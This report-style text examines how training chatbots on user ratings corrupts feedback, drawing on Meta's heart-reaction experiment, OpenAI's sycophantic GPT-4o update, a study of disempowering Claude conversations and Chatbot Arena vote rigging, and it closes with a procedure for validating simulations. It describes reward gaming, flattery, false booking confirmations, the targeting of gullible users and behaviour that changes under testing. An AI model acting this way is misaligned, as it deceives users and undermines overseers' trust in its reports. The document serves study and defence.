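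Meta randomly assigned users in the live test to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain, 0.7% to 18.7%, barely excludes zero. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave dozens of hearts. The aggressive version's gain, with an interval of 19% to 37%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

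The trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it replied to each message with a goodbye. In the data used to train the predictor, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

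The farewells are the most obvious fault, but they can explain only a small part of the gain. If a message with "bye" still gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. The other 26 points presumably come from the warmer tone. The farewells are a clear case of gaming, since the heart button worked normally and the model exploited a pattern in how people use it. The tone is harder to classify. Some users may prefer it, while others may click because it has put them in a good mood, which is closer to tampering.

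### A predictor tested on the wrong models

Han and colleagues had checked their predictor before relying on it. They took ten earlier models that Meta had tested on live users, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged each model's predicted-heart scores. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed. The researchers concluded that the score could help decide which models to release, as long as the company also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

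None of the ten models had been trained to raise the score, so the correlation does not show how well the predictor works on a model that has. Suppose all ten said "bye" in 0.6% to 0.8% of their replies. Even if the predictor greatly overrated farewells, the error would hardly affect how it ranked these models. Training on the score would then reward farewells until they became common, and the same error would greatly inflate the score. The tampering detector in REALab failed for the same reason.

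The three-way live test is better evidence, because two of its models had been trained on the score. They scored 18% and 33% higher than the baseline and received 9.7% and 28% more hearts. The predictor got the direction of both gains right and somewhat overestimated their size, though both errors are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, since the predictor learned from data with far more hearts than real traffic. Meta did not optimise very hard. At each step the model produced four replies and learned from the best one, with a penalty for straying from the original model. Stronger optimisation might make the predictor much less accurate.

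Even an accurate forecast of hearts is useful only if hearts still indicate satisfaction. The link between hearts and returning users came from models that weren't trained to collect hearts. A heart given because the chatbot said goodbye too early may not predict a user's return in the same way. To check this, Meta would have to compare how many users of each version returned, but the paper doesn't report those figures.

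### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and found out afterwards that its users' approval had been misleading. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

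OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

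The user trial was a poor check on this change. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by that same approval, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. People who enjoy flattery will reward it in a trial as well as in training.

It is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it also mentioned fresher data and changes to memory, and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. To separate the effects of these three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for every combination. Neither account reports such a comparison.

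Even a full comparison might not give a single figure for the thumbs signal's contribution. Suppose that each change alone raises a sycophancy score by 1 point, any two together raise it by 2, and all three raise it by 9. The thumbs signal then accounts for 1 point if OpenAI adds it first and 7 if it adds it last. In that case, removing the signal would have prevented most of the increase, even though it would be wrong to call the signal the cause.

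### What the simulation had anticipated

Williams and colleagues published their experiments five months before OpenAI's update. Like the updated model, their simulated assistant learned to validate harmful impulses, and standard tests largely missed this. They chose which version to keep by its ratings. OpenAI did not choose its model on ratings alone, but favourable signals from users decided the release. The simulated users' background notes represented memory, but this parallel is weaker. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a general effect.

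The simulation was less informative about how several rewards would interact. Its assistant learned from user ratings alone in most runs, and adding safety data made little difference. In ChatGPT, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several reward signals, and OpenAI's primary reward had apparently kept sycophancy down until the balance shifted. The simulation may understate how much other training data can help, or the primary reward may have discouraged sycophancy in a way that the added safety data did not.

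GPT-4o's sycophancy was also easier to notice than the most worrying behaviour in the simulation. If an assistant encouraged 2% of its users to relapse and treated everyone else properly, expert testers would probably not notice anything odd, and the company might take far longer than a weekend to find the problem. OpenAI's account doesn't include anything like this or the false booking confirmations, but that is only weak evidence that they did not happen, because the company was describing a problem that had become obvious.

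The episode therefore supports Williams and colleagues' existence claim, but only to the extent that the ratings contributed. The researchers made no claim about rates, so the episode does not test one.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Well-liked replies can harm users in ways other than flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the company's assistant Claude that had "disempowerment potential". These conversations could distort a user's beliefs, or involved a user handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions. In some, Claude agreed that a user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it declared a user's partner a narcissist, or wrote every message to a love interest, with instructions on when to send it.

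Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe type, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated over about a year. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

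The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, while users who had acted against their own values, or accepted judgements that conflicted with them, gave much worse ones. This difference partly reflects how the researchers identified each harm. They often recognised the second kind by expressions of regret, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Most of the users with false beliefs had expressed no regret, and had not yet discovered that they had been misled.

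These figures do not prove that the disempowering replies caused the good ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may rate it generously whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in every subject area, so topic alone does not fully explain the ratings, but people discussing the same topic also differ from one another.

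The sorting of conversations was also imperfect. A Claude model rated them on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a lenient standard, because the model and a person could differ by one level and still disagree on whether a conversation was "mild" or "moderate", the lowest level that was flagged.

A developer does not have to pass the users' bias on to the model. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among the answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it did not simply reproduce users' thumbs ratings. The result is consistent with OpenAI's explanation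 that other rewards can offset what users' ratings encourage, although the preference model did not discourage disempowering replies.

In most of the flagged conversations, users sought validation, verdicts or instructions, and Claude supplied them. This makes the simulated gameable users of Williams and colleagues, who wanted approval from the start, seem more realistic. But only about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. If gameable users were equally rare, the earlier calculation implies that targeting them would be worthwhile only if the assistant gave them harmful replies at a rate at least 299 times the rate at which it mistakenly gave such replies to other users. This is only a hint about the order of magnitude, because vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable and a share of conversations is not a share of users.

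### Trolls

Researchers at Meta expected some malicious raters when the company opened BlenderBot 3, an early public chatbot, to American adults in 2022. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter out such raters. They used labels from simulated users to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. The classifier mislabelled 4% of test messages when all the users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

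The most successful filter against these trolls discarded all data from users who disagreed too often with a trained model, and doubtful labels from everyone else. It reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 8% for a filter given the exact list of false labels. Another kind of troll sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled all of them safe. No filter did better than ordinary training against this second kind, and most raised the error rate. Ju and colleagues also used real messages from BlenderBot 3, but those had no ratings, so their study does not show how real trolls rate a chatbot.

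In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had real ratings and also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages, an outside check that field studies seldom include. About 30% of BlenderBot's users had conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial because more than 5% of the messages triggered a safety filter. The table gives the share of the chatbot's messages that crowdworkers considered good.

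| User's rating | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Ratings from adversarial conversations were slightly less informative, but they still tended to favour better messages. These users behaved nothing like simulated trolls who reverse four labels in five. Ordinary disagreement was a bigger problem. Across all conversations and reasons for dislike, crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that users had disliked. The crowdworkers' judgement is not the true feedback either, because a transcript may not show them what the user had hoped to hear.

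### Rigged votes

A lone troll has little influence on a large service, but an organised group could have more. Researchers have studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, vote for the better one and then learn which models wrote them. The votes determine a widely followed ranking and can also serve as preference data, as they did for one of the reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues.

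A dishonest voter first has to recognise the model they want to promote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, with well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could identify most target models with over 95% accuracy. They then added false votes to an offline copy of the ranking. Changing a model's position within the top five took between 163 and 3,756 votes. Moving the second-placed model, which had about 20,000 genuine votes, into first place took 696.

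The attacker needs far more comparisons than these vote counts, because the website chooses which models appear. The 696 votes required about 45,000 comparisons, most of which did not include the target. Across the top five, the attacks took between 10,000 and 237,000 comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by rigging votes even in comparisons that don't include it. The ranking software fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models can shift the position of a third. An attacker can lower the model just above the target by voting against it whenever that model appears. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker acted only on comparisons that included the target. In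 one test, the target never appeared and still rose five or six places from 92nd.

Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a ranking. Their total is not directly comparable with the one in Huang and colleagues' paper, because they count as "votes" all the comparisons an attacker makes, which Huang and colleagues call "interactions", and because the models started from different positions. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) summarises earlier work by Zhao and colleagues as showing that a model's rank can shift by up to five places if 10% of votes are hostile or merely careless.

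Both teams worked with past votes and did not alter the live ranking. At the time, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to rig it. They already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots, and they were adding logins and other checks. The results therefore show that a voting system with weak defences can be corrupted, but not that anyone has corrupted the Chatbot Arena ranking.

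Most simulations of tampering leave out third parties. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, each simulated user rates only their own conversation and isn't trying to change the assistant. This setup is reasonable for studying how the assistant affects its raters, but a training method that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to outsiders. Decoupled approval, for instance, stops an action from inflating its own rating but doesn't protect against a supervisor who lies.

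Defences against trolls could make tampering worse. A filter like the one Ju and colleagues tested removes people whose labels often differ from a model's predictions. If an assistant falsely confirms bookings and most diners believe it, a model trained on their ratings will predict a thumbs-up. The filter could then remove the few diners who check and complain, as if they were trolls. A simulation must include both tampering and trolls to reveal this conflict.

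### Limits of field evidence

None of these studies had access to the true feedback, so each used a substitute: crowdworkers for BlenderBot, an AI classifier for Claude, annotator-trained reward models for Meta AI, and the company's judgement after release for GPT-4o. Comparing a substitute with users' ratings can reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to decide which is right. That is fairly easy when the disagreement is over a delusion about surveillance, but much harder when it is over a warm tone that many people like.

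The people who rate are also unusual. On BlenderBot, 31% of users gave any feedback, and on Meta AI only one message in a thousand received a heart. Suppose 60 out of 100 users like a flattering reply and 40 dislike it. If 10% of the pleased users click a thumb but only 2% of the displeased users do, because the others leave, the company can expect 6 thumbs-up and 0.8 thumbs-down, which is 88% approval when the real figure is 60%. The people who rate may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential increasing in rated conversations during 2025, but could not tell whether Claude, its users or the group who chose to rate had changed.

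Outsiders can verify little of this, because companies hold the data. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the graph behind their 0.95 correlation, and OpenAI published no figures from its user trial. Sharma and colleagues released their classification instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis, but the conversations remain private. Meta did release the BlenderBot conversations and ratings, but that chatbot is now several generations old. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI had to explain its failure because users had noticed it, and a subtler failure might never have become public.

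Comparison groups are also rare. Meta's test of hearts had one, and it is the only study here that can show what training on real users' reactions caused, but in live use it mainly measured the hearts themselves. A comparison group reveals corruption only if the researchers also measure something the assistant has not been trained to raise, such as whether users still endorse the advice a month later. A company could assign some users to an assistant trained without their ratings, interview both groups afterwards and compare the answers with the thumbs ratings, but none of these studies did so.

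## Checks before relying on a simulated environment

People who simulate factories, hospitals and fire departments have long had to show that others can trust their models. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose under the conditions where it will be used. A designer can apply this idea to feedback corruption in nine steps. The early steps take little effort and determine what the later ones have to test.

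### 1. State the claim

Suppose a company wants to know whether its booking assistant will tell fewer lies if it learns from ratings that users give a day later instead of immediately. Answering this requires comparing the two rating schedules rather than estimating how often the assistant will lie in real use. Before building anything, the designer should write down the comparison and the product and users it concerns. Sargent warns that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. He also advises setting the acceptable error at the start. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to accept whatever error turns up.

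How realistic a simulation has to be depends on the type of claim it supports. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) contrast two models in *Simulation as Experiment*. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated it with measurements from the bay. Tests on it suggested that the dam would do nothing for the water supply and would cause ecological disaster. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembles no real city. It shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods, and extra realism could have obscured the cause. A model like Schelling's can support a claim that feedback tampering can occur, but a claim about how often it occurs needs a model calibrated to the real setting, as the bay model was.

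The designer also has to define what counts as tampering, and a small difference in a definition can change the results. Winecoff and colleagues found this when they tried to replicate a 2018 simulation in which Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt tested whether recommender systems make users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would. Both teams paired each user with the one whose tastes were most similar and measured how many items the two had in common. Chaney and colleagues chose the pairs using the algorithm's current estimate of users' tastes, while the replicators at first used the true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original definition, but two of the algorithms made them less alike under the replicators' initial definition.

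For the booking assistant, the designer has to decide whether "lying" includes asking for more details as if the tool had not failed. One training method might reduce explicit lies but increase this kind of evasion, so the definition could change which method looks better. Reporting separate counts of explicit lies and evasions, and at least one measure from earlier studies, would let readers compare results. If the designer cannot name a result that would count against the claim, there is no point in going on to the next step.

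### 2. Describe the real channel

The designer next needs a description of who rates the assistant, how often, what they can see at the time, how the software stores the ratings and when training uses them. The designer can check this description by following a few real ratings from the click to the training batch. This may reveal, for example, that the software attaches a thumbs-down to the last message when the user meant an earlier one.

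The description should include anything that affects what raters notice. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that increases a user's screen magnification. This mostly affects the user's work but may also make parts of a feedback survey harder to see.

An assistant can only tamper with feedback that people have yet to give, so it has little or no opportunity if a developer trains it once on old ratings. Kumar and colleagues expect that in practice developers will alternate between collecting data and training, which would give the assistant that opportunity. In that case, a simulation of a single round of training would not reproduce the problem.

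According to Sargent, bad data are often why attempts to validate a model fail, and modellers can do little to establish whether their data are correct. He recommends checking outliers and, if they are genuine, building their cause into the model. This is especially important here because accounts that give a thumbs-up to everything may belong to bots or to the gameable users whom the simulation is about. A designer who deletes these accounts as noise could conclude that the product has no such users.

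If the company does not know who rates its assistant, the designer can still make an existence claim about a stated type of user, but cannot make a rate claim until somebody collects that information.

### 3. Match each part to the simulation

The designer should note what represents each part of the real channel in the simulation and which way any difference is likely to bias the result. The table does this for a booking assistant in a simulation like that of Williams and colleagues.

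| Real product | Simulation | Likely effect on measured tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The booking tool usually works. | It always fails. | Overstates how often lies occur |
| Some users check for a confirmation email before rating. | Users cannot check. | Overstates the reward for lying |
| After an error, the assistant can suggest another way to book. | The error message tells it not to suggest booking. | Probably overstates lying, because honest replies are less helpful |
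| Users remember earlier lies. | Each conversation is separate. | Overstates how long a trick keeps working |
| Users can grow attached over months. | Conversations have two assistant replies. | Understates slow manipulation |
| Few users rate. | Every conversation gets a score. | Overstates the speed of learning, with an uncertain effect on who becomes a target |

The designer should not assume that opposite biases cancel out, since nobody knows their sizes, but their directions still help in interpreting results. If the assistant tampers even though every important omission makes tampering harder, the claim that such tampering can occur becomes stronger. If it remains honest even though every omission makes tampering easier, the null result deserves more weight than usual.

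People who know the product should also read some transcripts, a check that Sargent calls face validity. This can catch basic faults. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, a model built to simulate users, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

When a mismatch affects the part of the channel that produces the behaviour, the designer has to rebuild that part. Otherwise, stating the mismatch and narrowing the claim may be enough.

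### 4. Run controls

An assistant might give false confirmations because it has learned to influence ratings, or because training has made it worse at reading error messages. The designer can separate these explanations by training a second copy on ratings it cannot influence. In the booking simulation, this copy's ratings could come from a simulated user who sees the tool's output but not the assistant's account of it. If both copies give false confirmations equally often, influence over the rater is probably not the cause.

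Simulation is well suited to testing the effect of a single feature, because the experimenter can change that feature alone. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021), which discusses simulations of recommender systems, notes that real applications differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to isolate one cause.

The designer also needs a baseline agent, such as the assistant before training, and should report true return and corruption together for each agent. Low corruption means little if the agent also did badly at its task, because it may have learned nothing. High corruption with a high true return may be harmless, since, as Kumar and colleagues point out, an agent can corrupt feedback that is irrelevant to the task. The worrying combination is high corruption with a low true return when the copy with the secure channel does well.

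Running the simulation at extreme settings is another easy check. If the booking tool always works, false confirmations should disappear, and if no users are gameable, there should be nobody to target. If either behaviour still appears in the results, the measuring software probably has a fault. Repeated runs with identical settings show how much of any difference between results could be due to chance.

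Sargent favours having an independent team decide whether a high-risk model is valid, preferably while its developers are still building it. The team would need the training conversations. Williams and colleagues compare targeted manipulation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present. An evaluator without the cue may never trigger that behaviour.

### 5. Vary the uncertain inputs

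A designer has to guess some of the simulation's inputs. Sensitivity analysis means changing these inputs and seeing how much the results change. If a small change in one has a large effect, Sargent advises making that input accurate enough before using the model.

In a study of feedback tampering, the designer should vary four inputs together because each can change the effect of the others. They are the share of gameable users, the quality of the cues that identify them, how long a corruption lasts, and how often people give ratings.

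Changing an input can also affect the measurement. When Williams and colleagues removed the notes that described some users as gullible, the model that scored harm no longer counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful. They estimated that this lowered the highest possible harm score to about 85%. A reader comparing the raw scores might have thought the assistant had become less harmful.

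To check persistence, the designer can compare corruption that affects one rating, one conversation or all later ratings. Kumar and colleagues built lasting shifts into REALab's registers because, they say, a simulated channel should reproduce whatever aspects of real corruption its designer considers important.

Rating frequency is easy to overlook, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. The following calculation is hypothetical and does not come from any of the experiments, except that it borrows the 0.1% reaction rate that Meta reported for hearts. At that rate, a million messages yield 1,000 ratings. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, that everyone sends equally many messages, and that gameable users rate $k$ times as often as others. Their share of the ratings is

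$$\frac{0.02\,k}{0.02\,k + 0.98}.$$

If gameable users rate as often as everyone else, $k$ is 1 and they supply 20 of the 1,000 ratings. If they rate ten times as often, they supply about 170. Suppose also that early in training the assistant gives a harmful reply to 5% of their messages, and that these replies are as likely as others to get a rating.

| Source of ratings for a million messages | All ratings | From gameable users | For harmful replies to gameable users |
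|---|---|---|---|
| Real product, everyone rates equally often | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Real product, gameable users rate ten times as often | 1,000 | about 170 | about 8 |
| Simulation that scores every message | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The simulated assistant has 1,000 chances to learn that a harmful reply pleases a gameable user, while the real one has between one and eight. The simulation therefore greatly overstates how quickly an assistant would learn this from a million messages. A service with a billion messages would have a thousand times as many ratings, so a real assistant could still learn this with enough time and scale.

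The simulation may also understate the incentive to target gameable users. These users supply 2% of the simulation's scores, but they would supply 17% of real ratings if they rated ten times as often as other users. In the earlier targeting condition, the highest error rate at which targeting is worthwhile would then rise from 1.8% to about 18%. Gameable users could plausibly rate more often, since Meta's hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the chatbot. But people who bond with a chatbot are not necessarily gameable, so the company would have to measure the difference in rating rates.

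How the software turns scores into labels also matters. In most runs, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round and labelled a sixteenth of them good and a sixteenth bad, or ten of each. At a 0.1% reaction rate, 160 conversations per round would yield about one rating every six rounds. Ranking can also increase a small group's influence. If gameable users sent 20,000 of a million messages, and all of these ranked in the top sixteenth (62,500 messages), 2% of messages would supply 32% of the thumbs-up labels.

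Scoring every message is more realistic if the developer trains a predictor on the few real ratings and uses it to score the unrated messages, as Meta did. The designer should then simulate this stage too, by generating 1,000 ratings, fitting a predictor to them and training the assistant on the predictor's scores. If only 20 of those ratings come from gameable users, the predictor may miss these users entirely.

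If the conclusion changes as an input varies within its plausible range, the designer should measure that input in the real product or state the values for which the conclusion holds.

### 6. Change the simulator's model and prompt

An assistant may learn to exploit quirks of the language model that simulates the user, or of the wording of that model's prompt. The designer should therefore repeat the experiment with simulated users from other model families and with reworded prompts.

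In the therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues, for example, one informative change to the prompt would be to delete the statement that gameable users want approval and give the rating model only a description of the person. If the assistant still learned to encourage the person's habit, the result would depend less on the instructions. If it didn't, the original experiment would have shown mainly that an assistant can learn to satisfy a preference the designer wrote down.

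The tasks should also vary. Kumar and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which an agent has to do well across a class of tasks, and feedback is its only way to learn which task it faces. This makes it harder for a designer to build the answer into the agent.

Agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt. Zhou and colleagues caution that such agreement cannot replace a check with people. In their study, most general-purpose models made the agent's task easier than people did, so a majority of simulators could agree and still be wrong.

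Other researchers can make these changes only if they have the code and the prompts. Winecoff and colleagues needed months to replicate the main findings of two simulations, although both papers described their methods in great detail.

An effect that appears with only one simulator is evidence only that the effect can occur with that simulator. When comparing training methods, the important check is whether the same method does better with another simulator. If the ranking reverses, the comparison is unreliable even if each result was statistically significant.

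### 7. Test on human data not used for tuning

A designer who adjusts a simulated user until it matches a set of human ratings cannot use the same ratings to show that it works. The usual solution is to build the simulated user with part of the data and test it on the rest. Zhou and colleagues kept their participants' conversations out of any simulator's training, and they recommend testing a simulator on users and tasks that were not used to improve it.

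General measures such as the User-Sim Index leave out responses to manipulation, so the human data should include ratings of both honest and manipulative replies. In the booking case, volunteers could play customers with imaginary bookings, rate either an honest report or a false confirmation, and learn the truth immediately afterwards. They have less at stake than real diners, but the test harms nobody. Researchers can then compare how much higher people rate the false confirmation than the honest report with the same difference in the simulator's ratings.

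The sample has to be large enough to detect a bad simulator. If 20 people rate each reply and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages is about ±1.6 points. A simulator that exaggerated the advantage of lying by a full point would usually pass a test that checked only for a significant difference from people. With 400 people per reply, the interval narrows to about ±0.35 points.

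Sargent calls the chance of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk" and says modellers must keep it small. One way is to require the whole confidence interval for the simulator's error to lie within the range chosen at the start. A small sample then leads to an inconclusive result rather than to wrongly accepting the simulator.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the main conclusions and the ranking of agents stay the same.

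A simulator that fails this test can still show what an assistant learns from that simulator. But to compare training methods for real users, the designer needs a revised version that passes the test on new data.

### 8. Test whether the agent recognises the set-up

The experiments with graders showed that a capable model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, which could bias the result in either direction.

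Sargent describes a "Turing test" for simulations, in which experts try to tell a model's output from the real system's. A designer can similarly ask the assistant to tell simulated conversations from real ones that users have agreed to share. If the assistant does no better than chance, its behaviour is unlikely to be explained by recognising the simulation. If it does better, the designer still has to find out whether it uses this ability when it isn't asked to.

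The next test is to remove the signs of artificiality and see whether the behaviour changes. In the standard therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues, the notes on every user had the same layout, including lists of "thought patterns" and "character traits". Real users' stored histories would probably be messier. A designer could make the notes less uniform without changing the information in them, then compare how often the assistant encourages harmful behaviour with each version.

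Asking the assistant directly whether it recognised a test is less reliable. When the same researchers confronted a trained model about treating users differently, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit the difference and defend it. Its answers about recognising a test might be equally unhelpful.

If removing signs that the environment is artificial changes the model's behaviour, the original result applies only to situations that the model treats as tests. The designer should then use the less artificial version and repeat the controls.

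### 9. Predict a field quantity

The final test is to use the simulation to predict a figure for the real product before anyone has seen that figure. Matching known figures is weaker evidence, because a designer can keep adjusting the simulation until it reproduces them.

The designer should predict a quantity that does not depend on the ratings the assistant may be corrupting. For the booking assistant, the designer might predict that the next version will report 2% to 4% of failed bookings as successes, and give the prediction to someone outside the team before an auditor checks the logs.

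A forecast about a change is often more informative. Suppose the simulation predicts that if the app starts showing users the tool's output, retraining will halve false confirmations. A rival explanation, that training favours cheerful replies regardless of what users can see, predicts no such fall. The result would help decide between the two explanations as well as test the predicted size of the fall.

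If the prediction is wrong, the designer should not make the rate claim. They can find and correct the faulty input, but they have then used the audited figure for tuning, so the corrected simulation needs a new prediction to test it. A correct prediction supports the claim only under similar conditions. Sargent recommends periodic reviews for models used over a long time, and a new assistant, interface or group of users would be a good reason for one.

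Field tests are necessary, but running simulations first is still useful. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that success in a simulation does not justify claiming success in the real world, but it also notes that simulations can catch problems that would otherwise appear only after deployment.

### Does validation defeat the purpose?

One objection to this procedure is that full validation would require the harmful experiment the simulation was meant to avoid. To check a predicted rate at which an assistant encourages relapse, a company would have to train it on real users' ratings and wait for people to relapse. The prediction would remain untested whenever this experiment was too dangerous to run, which is also when the company would have more need for a simulation.

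Other modellers face a version of this problem. Sargent says they usually can't have very high confidence in a model of a system when nobody can collect data on the system's behaviour. They then have to explore the model's behaviour thoroughly, ask experts whether it is reasonable and compare it with other valid models.

Existence claims and comparisons need less than full validation. To show that training can produce false booking confirmations, a company needs evidence that real users cannot see tool errors and that they prefer apparent success. It can get the first from the product's design and the second from volunteers with imaginary bookings, without training an assistant to deceive real customers. To compare training methods, the company can test whether the simulation ranks them correctly on low-risk requests, such as restaurant suggestions. This is weaker evidence about conversations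 on addiction, where the ranking might differ.

A company can also investigate harm that has already happened. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the calculation of the firm's profits. Regularly selling every asset would expose the fraud but would be expensive, so the firm could sell a random sample instead. A booking company could call the restaurants for a random sample of its past confirmations, which would let it estimate the rate of false ones without causing any more.

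The objection remains strong for claims about the rate of severe harm. A designer may measure how often tools fail, how people rate lies and how many users are gameable, and still be wrong about what happens when these factors combine in training. Without a field test, such a simulation can support a range of estimates under stated assumptions, but not a validated rate. A company that decides to train on users' ratings anyway will be running the field test itself, so it should at least record its prediction first, begin with low-risk requests and stop if audits find more harm than it predicted.
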